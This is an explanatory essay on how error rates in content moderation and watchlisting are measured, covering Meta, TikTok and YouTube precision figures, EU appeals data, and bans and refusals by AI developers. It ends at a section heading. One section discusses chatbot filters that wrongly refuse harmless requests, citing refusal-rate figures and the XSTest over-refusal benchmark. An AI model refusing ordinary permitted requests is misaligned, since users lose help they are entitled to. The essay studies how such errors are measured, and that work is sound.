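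Both statements describe the same errors. In a million posts, if Meta removes 1%, that is 10,000 posts, and if a tenth of those removals are wrong, 1,000 harmless posts disappear. They make up 10% of the removals and 0.1% of the million. In general:

share of all content wrongly removed = share removed × (1 − precision)

The 0.1% is close to the false positive rate because nearly all posts are harmless. Like the banks' rates, it would look good for almost any system that removes few posts.

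Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, reports that Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the quarter, or about 570,000 a day across both.

A count of mistakes can fall without decisions becoming more accurate. In *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta wrote that it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75% since it began its efforts to reduce them. Removing 75% fewer posts, with no change in precision, would have the same effect. The Danish study cites an analysis by Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Meta cut the amount of moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025. This doesn't explain the American figure, because it covers a different region, but it shows that a company can reduce enforcement by that much in a year.

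The newest figures, in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), put precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Instagram's share of wrong removals therefore fell from about 13% to about 8%. Meta's method produces a 95% range for each estimate, but Meta gives none for these headline figures. Instagram's five-point rise in precision could be due to chance if each sample contained only 200 posts, but probably not if each contained 1,000. Meta presumably labels far more than 1,000, but readers can't check this.

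An average over several months can also hide a short failure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug raised false positives by more than 100% for "a very brief period" in the fourth quarter of 2025. Otherwise, the rate of mistakes stayed about the same. Meta doesn't say how many days the bug lasted or how many people it affected. If wrongful removals were still usually about 570,000 a day, the bug raised them to more than a million a day.

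If a bug doubled false positives for three days in a quarter, precision for the whole quarter would fall only from 90% to 89.7%. A daily check might miss the bug too. A sample of 3,460 removals spread over the quarter comes to about 38 a day, of which about 4 would be wrong on a normal day and 7 during the bug, a difference that could easily be chance. To catch such failures quickly, a company needs larger daily samples or another warning sign, such as a sudden jump in removals.

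### When the reviewers change

Re-reviewing removals can't show what the system missed, so Meta publishes *prevalence*, the estimated share of content views that were views of violating content. If 10 of every 10,000 views were of violating posts, prevalence is 0.1%. Labellers estimate it from a sample of the content that people viewed. Because prevalence counts views, a violating post raises it in proportion to how often people see the post.

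Measuring rare violations precisely requires large samples. If 0.1% of views are violating, a random sample of 10,000 would include about 10 of them, give or take 6. Meta publishes ranges as narrow as 0.10% to 0.11%, which would require about 1.6 million labelled views if every view were equally likely to be sampled. Meta could label fewer by sampling suspicious content more heavily and reweighting the results.

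The estimates also depend on how reviewers label the samples. In the third quarter of 2025, measured prevalence rose for nudity and for violent and graphic content on both platforms, and for bullying and harassment on Facebook. Meta attributed this largely to better reviewer training and changed review procedures, which affected the labelling. It gave the same explanation the next quarter, when the figure for nudity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%.

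If the same people label both kinds of sample, the training would affect precision as well. Reviewers who learn to recognise more violations will find more of them among the posts that stayed up, which raises prevalence, and more among the removed posts, which raises precision. This could explain some of Instagram's improvement from 87% to 92%. Meta could check by having newly trained reviewers relabel an old sample.

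In March 2026, Meta announced that it was using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. In those reports, the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credits to large language models that closed gaps in enforcement. Meta may well be right, but if similar models both remove nudity and measure what is left, the measuring model will probably miss the same images as the removing model, and measured prevalence will fall further than actual prevalence. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose by 0.05 percentage points on both platforms, which Meta attributes to real-world events.

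### What other platforms call accuracy

TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions from July to December 2025 were correct, according to Social Media Today (2026). For the previous half-year, TikTok (2025) reported 99.2%. The two figures probably don't measure the same thing, because TikTok has changed its definition of an error several times, so the difference may not reflect a decline in accuracy.

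TikTok's *DSA Transparency report September 2023* defined the error rate as the share of appealed videos and adverts that TikTok put back, which was about 6%. The next report, *DSA Transparency report October to December 2023*, defined it as the share of original decisions that TikTok overturned, which was 1.4%. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 videos, users appeal 200 of the removals, and the platform reverses 12. The error rate is 6% under the first definition and 1.2% under the second. Both definitions treat a removal that nobody appeals as correct.

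Since July 2025, the EU has required large platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall in a common template. The template doesn't specify what counts as a correct decision or which cases to test. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the first set of results, for the second half of 2025, in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*.

The three numbers can be checked against each other. Let A be accuracy (the share of all tested cases that the system judged correctly), P precision, R recall and h the share of tested cases that were harmful. Misses make up h(1 − R) of all cases, and false positives make up hR(1 − P)/P. Together they equal 1 − A, so

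h = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P]

The last column of the table applies this formula to the platforms' own figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied harmful share of tested cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
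| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86% | 0.15% | About 1% |

Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy figures can't all come from the same set of cases. A precision of 94% means false positives are at most 6% of all cases tested, and a recall of 95% means misses are at most 5%. Accuracy would therefore be at least 89%, but Snapchat reports 84%.

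YouTube's accuracy of 98.9% is almost exactly what a system that never flagged anything would achieve on the same cases. YouTube's recall means that it caught about one in 670 violating items, which is hard to believe for a platform that reports about 30 million removals and other actions on its own initiative. YouTube probably counts something unusual as a miss.

TikTok's figures imply the opposite kind of test, in which 964 of every 1,000 cases were harmful. The system would catch 904 of these, miss 60 and wrongly flag 22 harmless cases. Flagging everything would give an accuracy of 96%, higher than TikTok's 91.8%. The cases can't be typical uploads, since TikTok removes only about 0.5% of those worldwide. TikTok may have tested cases that had already been flagged some other way. Or the 93.8% it reports as recall may measure something else, because Social Media Today gives the same figure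 as the share of enforcement that was automated.

Comparing platforms by accuracy is therefore pointless. Precision is somewhat better, but it also depends on what each platform checks. Instagram's 97% covers automated moderation in the EU. Meta's global figure for one quarter of the same period was "more than 87%", and it covers most enforcement by software and people. Depending on the figure used, a reader could conclude that Instagram is wrong in one of every 33 removals or one of every eight.

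TikTok's reinstatements show a similar gap. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* reports that TikTok put back 8.36 million, or 4.8%, of the 175.3 million videos it removed worldwide in the last quarter of 2025. That is twice the 2.4% rate of wrong flags implied by its precision in the EU. The two rates don't contradict each other, but they aren't interchangeable, because the reinstatement rate covers the whole world and includes human decisions.

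The template also calls for results in each of the EU's 24 official languages, which would show whether they are worse for languages with fewer speakers. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of content.

### Checking what the system let through

An operator can audit the posts its system passed in the same way as the posts it removed. *PINSIEVE* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this for one kind of low-quality content. Simple models handle the easy cases first. A larger model that reads both images and text then scores the doubtful ones. Those with low scores pass automatically, and the rest go to human reviewers.

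Reviewers see nearly every case the model sends them, but without sampling they would never see the cases it wrongly passed. Pinterest therefore also has people label a random sample of the passed cases. It records each item's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly, as Stripe did with released payments.

The new model passes 42% of the doubtful cases, compared with 20% for the previous system. It misses an estimated 13.18% of the low-quality items among them, a slightly lower rate than before. Reviewers' productivity rose by about a quarter.

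As an example with invented totals, suppose 1,000 of 10,000 doubtful items are low-quality, and the model passes 4,200 items, including 132 low-quality ones. If Pinterest audits 5% of what the model passed, people label 210 items and find about 7 low-quality ones. Each counts as 20, so the estimate is about 140 misses. But with so few in the sample, the estimated miss rate could easily fall between 4% and 21%. To tell whether a new model misses slightly less than the old one, a company needs to audit far more items.

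The 13.18% also applies only to the doubtful cases. The calculation leaves out low-quality items that the simpler models passed at the start, so Pinterest's overall miss rate could be higher or lower. Gao and colleagues cap extreme weights, which makes the estimate more stable but too low if the capped items include many misses.

Random audits can also supply cases for retraining. In one test, Gao and colleagues retrained the model on randomly chosen past cases. When it passed the lower-scoring half of new items, it missed 16% of the low-quality ones. A version retrained on the model's known mistakes missed 72%. Those mistakes were unrepresentative because the company had found them mostly where people were already looking.

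### Refusals by AI developers' filters

Chatbot developers face a similar problem with filters that stop conversations about, for example, building biological weapons. A wrongful refusal is a false positive. The user's question is still available afterward, so someone can judge it again.

Published figures mostly measure how often the filters refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, reported that the filter raised the refusal rate in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for a later version.

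A low refusal rate limits how many harmless users the filter can affect, but it doesn't determine precision, the share of refusals that are correct. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, of which one in 100,000 is dangerous. A filter that refuses 0.05% stops 50,000 requests. Even if it catches all 1,000 dangerous ones, 98% of its refusals are wrong. Rereading a few hundred refused requests would show whether the real figure is close to that, though privacy rules may limit who can read them.

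Researchers also test chatbots on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). *XSTest*, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2024), contains 250 of these. Every refusal is a known mistake, but, as with Ali's test payments, the result doesn't measure the share of real users the chatbot wrongly refuses.

### The operator marks its own work

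All of these estimates judge decisions by the operator's own rules. A platform that banned every mention of politics, and enforced the ban perfectly, would have 100% precision. Changing the rules also changes the score. Meta relaxed several policies in January 2025 to allow more speech, so a removal that was correct in 2024 could count as a mistake a year later.

Outsiders can't easily recheck a platform's past decisions. The EU runs a public database in which platforms must record their moderation decisions, and the eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied added 630 million records in the second half of 2025. The records describe each decision but don't include the post or a link to it, so nobody can use them to judge whether the post broke the rules. The database may also be incomplete. YouTube reported taking 29.95 million actions on its own initiative under its terms of service,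 excluding ads, but the database contains only 0.17 million.

Reviewers may also share the system's errors, especially if the system was trained on their earlier decisions. Suppose 200 of 1,000 removals were wrong, many of them because the model misclassified a dialect word as an insult. If reviewers make the same mistake on 120 of those posts, measured precision is 92% instead of the true 80%. The reviewers would agree with one another, so the disagreement rate would not reveal the problem. The obvious remedy is to include reviewers who speak the dialect and had no part in training the model.

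This risk grows if software replaces human reviewers. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reports that Meta plans to move more of its human review requests to language models by the end of 2026. If the models that check a sample resemble those that made the decisions, a high score may only mean that the two sets of models agree.

Account bans are harder to review again than decisions about posts, because a ban may rest on months of behaviour or on signs that several accounts belong to one person. Yet according to the Danish study, suspensions make up most of the moderation decisions that Facebook and Instagram report in the EU. Meta's precision figure counts pieces of content, and Meta acknowledges that the figure doesn't yet cover every kind of enforcement.

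Even a perfectly accurate re-review measures how many flags were correct, not how much harm they prevented. Taking down a scam advert counts as one correct removal whether it happens before anyone sees the advert or after a million people have.

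## What appeals against removals and bans reveal

Appeals let people who lost a post or account choose which removals are reviewed again, whereas the platform chooses the removals in a re-review sample. These people may know things a reviewer doesn't, such as what a slang word means in their town. Platforms also receive far more appeals than they would pay people to review in a sample. But the people who appeal aren't a random selection of those affected, and many wrongful removals never lead to an appeal.

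### Where wrongful removals drop out of sight

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. The table follows those 100, using invented numbers.

| Stage | Wrongful removals that get this far |
|---|---|
| The platform removes the post | 100 |
| The author receives a notice | 90 |
| The author reads it and learns that they can appeal | 60 |
| The author appeals | 20 |
| The platform's reviewer reverses the removal | 15 |

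The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to notify users of removals, but a notice helps only if the user reads it. Trujillo and colleagues found that the median age of the material in Pinterest's recorded decisions was 372 days. Many of the users who posted it may have forgotten it or left the site.

Someone who reads the notice still has to find the appeal form and decide that the post is worth the effort. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says that users banned from the chatbot Claude must log in with the banned account to reach the form.

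The Act also lets platforms temporarily stop processing complaints from users who frequently file "manifestly unfounded" ones. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an analysis of the platforms' own EU reports, counts 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, of which YouTube imposed 1.52 million. If YouTube wrongly removes something from one of these users during the suspension, the mistake won't show up in its appeal figures.

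An internal reviewer may repeat the original mistake, especially if the user cannot explain it. The European Commission's preliminary view is that Meta's appeals process makes it hard for users to explain why they disagree or to supply evidence, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denies breaking the law.

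In the example, five authors with good cases lose their appeals. They could go to an independent dispute body, but *DSA Appeals* finds only about one such dispute for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. At that rate, a platform that gets 50 appeals per 1,000 removals would remove about 60,000 posts for each case that reached an independent body.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

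People whose posts did break the rules appeal too. Suppose 30 of them do, and the platform rejects all 30 appeals. It then records 1,000 removals, 50 appeals and 15 reversals, which is an overturn rate of 30%.

The true error rate in this example is 10%, but the platform can't calculate that from its records. If the 950 removals that nobody appealed were all correct, only the 15 reversed ones were wrong, or 1.5% of the total. If all 950 were wrong, the error rate was 96.5%. This range assumes that the internal reviewers decided every appeal correctly. If they could have been wrong about the 35 appeals they rejected, the upper limit is 100%.

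The lower limit is more useful. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, treat successful appeals as a minimum count of mistakes. Let D be the number of removals, R the number that the platform reversed on appeal, and ε the largest plausible share of reversals that were not real admissions of error. Then

share of removals that were wrong ≥ (1 − ε) × R / D

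Suppose a platform aims to get no more than 3% of its removals wrong. It removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals on appeal. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong and the platform missed its target. It could have met the target only if more than 36% of the reversals were made for some other reason.

Mistakes that nobody appealed can only add to the total, so it doesn't matter here that appellants are unusual. The platform also doesn't have to wait for every appeal, because if reversals come in steadily, they exceed the 30,000 that the target allows when about 64% of the appeals have arrived.

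Reversals on appeal give a minimum error rate only if the second reviewer judged the same evidence by the same rules. A platform may restore a post out of goodwill, because the author sent new information, or because the policy has changed, and none of these reasons shows that the original decision was wrong. Each reversal must also be of a removal included in the count. If a platform divides July's reversals by July's removals, some of those reversals will be of posts it removed in June. Agarwal and colleagues think mismatched records are the most likely explanation when a platform appears to have missed its target.

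A low number of reversals is not evidence that a system is accurate, because a platform can reduce the number by granting fewer appeals, without correcting any mistakes. It can also limit which removals users may appeal. If users can appeal only 2% of removals, at most 2% can be reversed, so reversals would stay below a 3% limit on wrongful removals even if the true share were much higher. And if appeal reviewers misapply a rule in the same way as the system, they will reject valid appeals.

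Agarwal and colleagues prove that an auditor can't test moderation quality by comparing reversals with a re-review sample and raising an alarm if they exceed the highest error rate that the sample allows. With a valid sample, that limit rises as moderation gets worse. If the limit is above the true error rate 97.5% of the time, the alarm will go off at most 2.5% of the time, however bad the moderation is. When it does go off, it points to a fault in the sample or the records.

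The same reasoning gives an upper limit on recall. Suppose the platform removed a million posts, and users' reports led it to confirm another 140,000 violations it had missed. Even if every removal was correct, recall was at most 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or about 88%. This limit holds only if the million includes every violating post the platform removed by any route.

### What European platforms report

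In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports a higher reversal rate for the second half of 2025. The largest platforms and shopping sites published outcomes for 45.3 million complaints and fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of them. Google Search had another 17.8 million complaints but published no outcomes, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 28% to 56%.

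Shopping sites raise the average reversal rate. The fashion retailer SHEIN reversed 93.5% of the decisions that users contested, and Google Shopping reversed 90.3%. Some of the reversed decisions may have been correct when they were made. For example, a site can rightly remove a listing that lacks a safety certificate, then restore it when the seller supplies one.

For social media, Trujillo and colleagues collected the number of moderation actions from the same reports, so it can be combined with the complaint figures. The last column shows the minimum error rate if every reversal corrected a real error and applied to one of these actions.

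| Platform | Actions (millions) | Appeals decided (millions) | Overturn rate | Reversals as a share of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 258.7 | 15.4 | 46.2% | 2.8% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 227.7 | 15.3 | 35.7% | 2.4% |
| YouTube, including ads | 78.2 | 7.0 | 9.6% | 0.9% |
| Snapchat | 19.8 | 0.13 | 11.8% | 0.08% |
| Total | 584.4 | 37.9 | 35.0% | 2.3% |

Across the five platforms, there were about 6.5 appeals for every 100 actions. The share of actions that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 2.3% to 95.8%, nearly the same range as in the invented example.

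TikTok's 2.8% is slightly higher than the 2.4% of automated flags that are wrong according to its own precision figure. The two figures would be consistent if about 13% of the reversals didn't belong in the comparison, and some probably don't. The complaints include some from people who wanted TikTok to remove a post they had reported, and some of the reversals must concern decisions from before July 2025.

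Snapchat's minimum is close to zero mainly because its users rarely appeal. YouTube's users appeal the most, and its overturn rate is the lowest. Its removals may be more accurate, its reviewers may be stricter, or a small group of users may be filing many unfounded appeals. If each of YouTube's 1.52 million suspensions followed two unfounded appeals, excluding those appeals would raise the overturn rate from 9.6% to about 17%.

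Platforms also differ in what they count as an appeal. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, reports that it approved 42% of users' appeals, rejected 48% and classed the other 10% as duplicates. Excluding the duplicates raises the overturn rate from 42% to 47%.

### Outside review, often without the evidence

The independent dispute bodies certified under the Act can disagree with a platform's own reviewers. The most detailed results come from one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, whose *Transparency Report* covers April 2025 to March 2026. People and organisations sent it more than 24,000 disputes. About 12,400 fell within its remit and contained enough information, and it made 10,285 decisions.

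| Decision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| For the user by default, without seeing the content | 7,378 | 72% |
| For the user after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| For the platform after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |

The Appeals Centre asks the platform for the disputed content. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the Centre can make a "default decision" in the user's favour. Such a decision shows that the platform didn't cooperate, but it isn't evidence that the original removal or ban was wrong.

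Counting default decisions as ordinary wins makes it look as though users were right in 88% of cases. This probably explains much of the high rate in *DSA Appeals*, which reports that 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes outside bodies decided in the second half of 2025 went against the platform. The paper suggests that users with strong cases may be more likely to persist, or that platforms may judge themselves too generously, but it doesn't mention default decisions.

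Missing information also affects the results from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that the body, where Eder and Russo work, found 84.4% of platforms' decisions unjustified. In disputes about restricted content that the platform was supposed to supply, 66% of User Rights' decisions rested on missing information, and nearly all of those went to the user. Where User Rights carried out a substantive legal review, it found 72.1% of platforms' decisions unjustified.

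When the Appeals Centre did see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. About three-quarters of the cases where it saw the content concerned possible misses, posts that a user had reported and the platform had left up. The Appeals Centre overturned the platform's decision in 63% of these. It can often review such posts without the platform's help, because they are still online and the user can send a link.

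The Appeals Centre saw the content in only about 600 of the nearly 1,800 removal disputes it decided. It overturned 52% of the removals in those 600 disputes. The rate was 65% for posts removed under rules on restricted goods and services, such as drugs or weapons, and 48% for nudity. Across all 1,800 disputes, the platforms' error rate could be anywhere from about 17%, if they were right in every case where the Centre did not see the content, to 84%, if they were wrong in all of them.

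The 600 also may not be typical. Platforms control what they send, so they could hold back the cases they expect to lose. Or they may find some posts easier to retrieve than others, which could bias the sample in either direction.

There is even less evidence on suspended accounts. Users sent in more than 14,000 requests about suspensions, and more than 5,000 were within the Appeals Centre's remit. The Appeals Centre received the content and made a decision in fewer than 150 of those cases, and it overturned 35% of the suspensions it reviewed. The true share of mistakes among the 5,000 or so eligible suspensions could therefore be anywhere from about 1% to 98%.

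Platforms sometimes told the Appeals Centre that they couldn't find the content, even though the user had supplied the agreed details. In other cases they sent only the text of the user's profile, or argued that the law didn't cover suspensions for repeated violations. Thomas Hughes, who runs the Appeals Centre, says platforms often blame "operational limitations", according to Courthouse News' *Big Tech’s moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe’s appeals system*.

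When reviewing a ban, the Appeals Centre asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Even if that post is harmless, the account's earlier behaviour may still justify the ban.

Winning an appeal doesn't guarantee that the user gets the post or account back, because the decisions aren't binding. Eder and colleagues report that the final outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90% of TikTok cases and about 13% of Meta cases. Appeals Centre Europe still doesn't receive consistent information about what platforms do with its decisions.

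### A police cartoon and 215 appeals

Appeals are much better at finding a mistake that a platform keeps repeating. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest in which officers beat a man on the ground. Facebook deleted it sixteen months later. The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up to review some of its decisions, explains how this happened in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022).

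Meta's Media Matching Service banks are databases of images that the company's reviewers have judged to break its rules. Software converts each image into a string of data called a hash, then looks for matches among new uploads and sometimes older posts. A human reviewer had put the cartoon in a bank meant for material about criminal organisations. Two reviewers were supposed to agree before an image entered that bank.

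The software then removed copies of the cartoon across the platform. Of the users affected, 215 appealed and 210 won. Each reversal restored one post but left the image in the bank. The number of successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but the image was still there a month later, when the Oversight Board took up the case.

Because the posts all contained the same image, it hardly matters here that the people who appealed weren't a random sample. Once Meta accepted that the cartoon broke no rules, it could conclude that the removals nobody had appealed were wrong too, and it reversed them. The inference would be weaker if the image's meaning depended on the caption, as it might if some users had posted it to praise a criminal gang.

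The case also gives a rare measure of mistakes in internal review. All 215 appeals concerned the same image, but five failed, so reviewers got about 2% of them wrong. The user whose case reached the Board had lost an appeal after Meta decided that the cartoon broke a different rule than the one first cited.

Meta could have spotted the problem long before the 215th appeal. If a third of appeals normally succeed, the chance that the first ten about an ordinary image all succeed is (1/3)¹⁰, or about one in 59,000. A platform that flagged every image whose first ten appeals all succeeded would get about 17 false alarms per million images checked, which a reviewer could clear in an afternoon.

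Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in 2023, describes a similar tool, an "appeals circuit breaker". It pauses enforcement against an image after a few successful appeals, if they make up a reasonable share of all appeals about it, so that someone can review the image again. Some teams already used it, and Meta expected more to adopt it. Meta declined to publish error rates for the banks, arguing that figures for one part of a larger system could confuse people. It also barred the Board from disclosing how many copies of the cartoon Meta had removed, so outsiders cannot work out what share of the affected users appealed.

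Outside bodies can find repeated misses in the same way. After a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, the non-profit Vigilia Tech sent Appeals Centre Europe hundreds of disputes about racist posts on Instagram, many of which compared Black players to monkeys. By the time it published its figures, the Appeals Centre had reviewed 20 of the disputes and overturned Meta's decision in all of them. A group that searches for such posts will have a high success rate, so this result can't be used to estimate how often Instagram misses racist abuse in general, but it does show that Instagram was failing to catch a particular, easily recognised insult.

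### Account bans by AI developers

AI developers also ban users, and Anthropic publishes how many of them appeal. The table combines Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) with its later editions, titled *System Trust and Reporting*, from August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Overturned | Overturn rate | Overturned as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
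| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the first half of 2026, the number of bans by Anthropic rose almost eightfold and the overturn rate tripled. The new bans may have been less accurate, reviewers may have become more lenient, or people with stronger cases may have begun to appeal. About 3.5% of banned users appealed, almost the same share as in the previous half-year.

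Subject to the caveats about goodwill and timing, the 42,000 overturned bans are a minimum count of mistaken bans. The owners of another 11 million banned accounts never appealed. If those bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, more than a million of them were mistakes. If they were wrong a tenth as often, about 116,000 were. The lower figure seems more plausible, because someone who opens hundreds of accounts to abuse the service has little reason to appeal each ban.

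The totals also mix different kinds of decision. Anthropic bans accounts for harmful use and for signing up from countries where it doesn't offer Claude. To detect harmful use, it runs versions of Claude that monitor conversations for particular violations, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). A location check probably has a very different error rate from a judgement about what somebody meant in a conversation, and a single overturn rate hides the difference.

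OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives headline figures for government requests and child-safety reports, but not for bans or appeals. Separate spreadsheets contain data on complaints from EU users. They count some warnings as suspensions, according to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, so dividing OpenAI's reversals by its suspensions would not give a rate comparable with Anthropic's.

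### Bad moderation or strong cases?

A high overturn rate could mean that a platform makes many mistakes or that the people who appeal mostly have good cases, and the same records are consistent with both explanations.

| Per 1,000 removals | Many mistakes | Few mistakes, strong appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 300 | 20 |
| Share of wrongly treated authors who appeal | 5% | 75% |
| Share of other authors who appeal | 5% | 3.6% |
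| Appeals | 50 | 50 |
| Reversals | 15 | 15 |

Selection of this kind could explain the gap between two of Meta's figures. Its re-review samples suggest that about one removal in ten is wrong, while Facebook and Instagram together reverse 36% of the decisions that EU users appeal. Both figures can be true if about 24% of wrongly treated users appeal and about 5% of the others do. That seems plausible, since people who know they broke a rule have less reason to appeal.

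If most of the reversals were real admissions of error, the five social platforms made millions of wrong decisions in six months, no matter how selectively people appealed. Hughes attributes many of the failures that reach the Appeals Centre to reviewers who miss the context or don't know the language well enough.

Selection can also make the overturn rate understate the platform's errors. Users who distrust the platform, or who can't argue in a language its reviewers understand, may be wrongly treated more often and appeal less. A language barrier doesn't always prevent appeals, though. Appeals Centre Europe accepts forms in only seven languages, which don't include Lithuanian or Slovak, yet Lithuania and Slovakia are among its top five countries for eligible disputes per head.

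A platform could test the two explanations by sending a random half of affected users a reminder that they can appeal. Suppose that, per 1,000 removals, the group without reminders files 50 appeals and wins 15, while the group with reminders files 100 and wins 20. Only 5 of the extra 50 appeals succeeded, which suggests that people with strong cases were already appealing. If 15 of them had succeeded, matching the 30% success rate without reminders, mistakes would seem about as common among people who need a reminder as among those who don't. Even with reminders, about 900 of every 1,000 removals would go unappealed, and the platform would have to review a random sample of those to learn how many were mistakes.

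## Redress when people are not told they were flagged

Users can appeal only if they know a platform has acted against them. Most people on the American terrorist watchlist don't know they are on it, because the government's general policy is to neither confirm nor deny a listing. A traveller whom officers keep searching can seek redress by asking an authority to correct a listing or flag, but has to do so without knowing whether there is anything to correct.

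Officials choose the names on the watchlist, and software only compares them with travellers' details, so the watchlist isn't an AI system. The obstacles to finding mistakes would be much the same if a model chose the names.

### How a name gets onto the list

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains in *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025) how the government adds a person to the list. An intelligence or law enforcement agency first nominates the person. Nominations for suspected international terrorism go through the National Counterterrorism Center, which stores the classified information behind them. Only the FBI nominates people for purely domestic terrorism. The Threat Screening Center, which the FBI runs, then accepts or rejects the nomination.

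Most entries on the list require "reasonable suspicion", which means officials must know or reasonably suspect that the person has engaged in terrorism, is doing so or intends to. Preparing or helping with an attack also counts. The consequences depend on which subset of the list officials put the person in.

| Subset | Who goes on it | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | People who meet the reasonable-suspicion test and pose a threat of violence, for example to an aircraft | Cannot board any flight to, from or over the United States |
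| Selectee List | People who meet the test and further, secret criteria | Extra airport screening, sometimes an air marshal on the flight |
| Expanded Selectee List | People who meet the test | May be the same as for the Selectee List |
| Other known or suspected terrorists | People who meet the test but fit none of the lists above | Permanent residents may lose the chance of citizenship or re-entry |
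| Watchlist exceptions | Associates of suspects who don't meet the test themselves | Loss of benefits such as faster airport security |

Reasonable suspicion does not specify a probability. If officials treat a one-in-ten chance of involvement in terrorism as enough, as many as nine in ten of the people they list could be harmless, even if they apply that standard perfectly. A review that uses the same standard and evidence would leave all of them on the list.

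Critics think the real standard is about that loose. In Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*, writers who had earlier criticised the list in work for the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, object that officials can nominate someone who might meet the criteria but probably doesn't. Officials can also consider religion or ethnicity, as long as it isn't the only reason.

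### Mistaken identity and mistaken suspicion

The list can harm innocent travellers if software confuses them with someone on it, or if officials listed them without good reason.

Mistaken identity comes mostly from similar names. Agencies set their software to return near matches as well as exact ones, because exact matching would miss a suspect whose name was misspelt. Suppose 5,000 Americans share a name with a listed suspect. If their birth dates fall evenly over 60 years, about 83 of them were born in the same year as the suspect, and there is only a 20% chance that any were born on the same date in that year. Checking full dates of birth would therefore clear nearly everyone, but a record based on an intercepted phone call might contain only a name and a rough age.

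Officials can usually settle cases of mistaken identity by comparing documents or fingerprints, so these errors can be counted. GAO's *Terrorist Watch List Screening* (2006) reports that agencies referred tens of thousands of possible matches to the screening center between December 2003 and January 2006, and that about half turned out to be the wrong person. The share was probably higher among all the matches that software produced, because airlines and border officers cleared the obvious mismatches themselves and generally kept no statistics on them.

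These errors affected only a small fraction of travellers, but the consequences were serious. Border officers could hold someone for several hours while they checked. In December 2004 and May 2005, two flights to the United States had to divert because of passengers who turned out not to be on the No Fly List.

Once an agency knows that it has the wrong person, it can record that fact to avoid repeating the mistake. By December 2005, more than 30,000 people had sent identity documents to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which put the great majority of these people on a "cleared list" for airlines. The border agency had annotated more than 10,300 records by September 2006 and credited the notes with preventing over 7,200 needless inspections.

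According to Just Security, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog for counterterrorism programmes, found in January 2025 that 40% of the people agencies initially flag as possible matches are not the person on the list. That looks like a modest improvement on 2006, but the two figures may cover different stages of the checking.

An unjustified listing is much harder to detect, because no document can prove that a person has no plans to attack a plane. GAO describes three ways a person can remain on the list without good reason: the information against them may turn out to be false, an innocent traveller's details may end up in a suspect's record, or circumstances may change, for example if the person cuts ties with a suspect.

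### What 289 inquiries reveal

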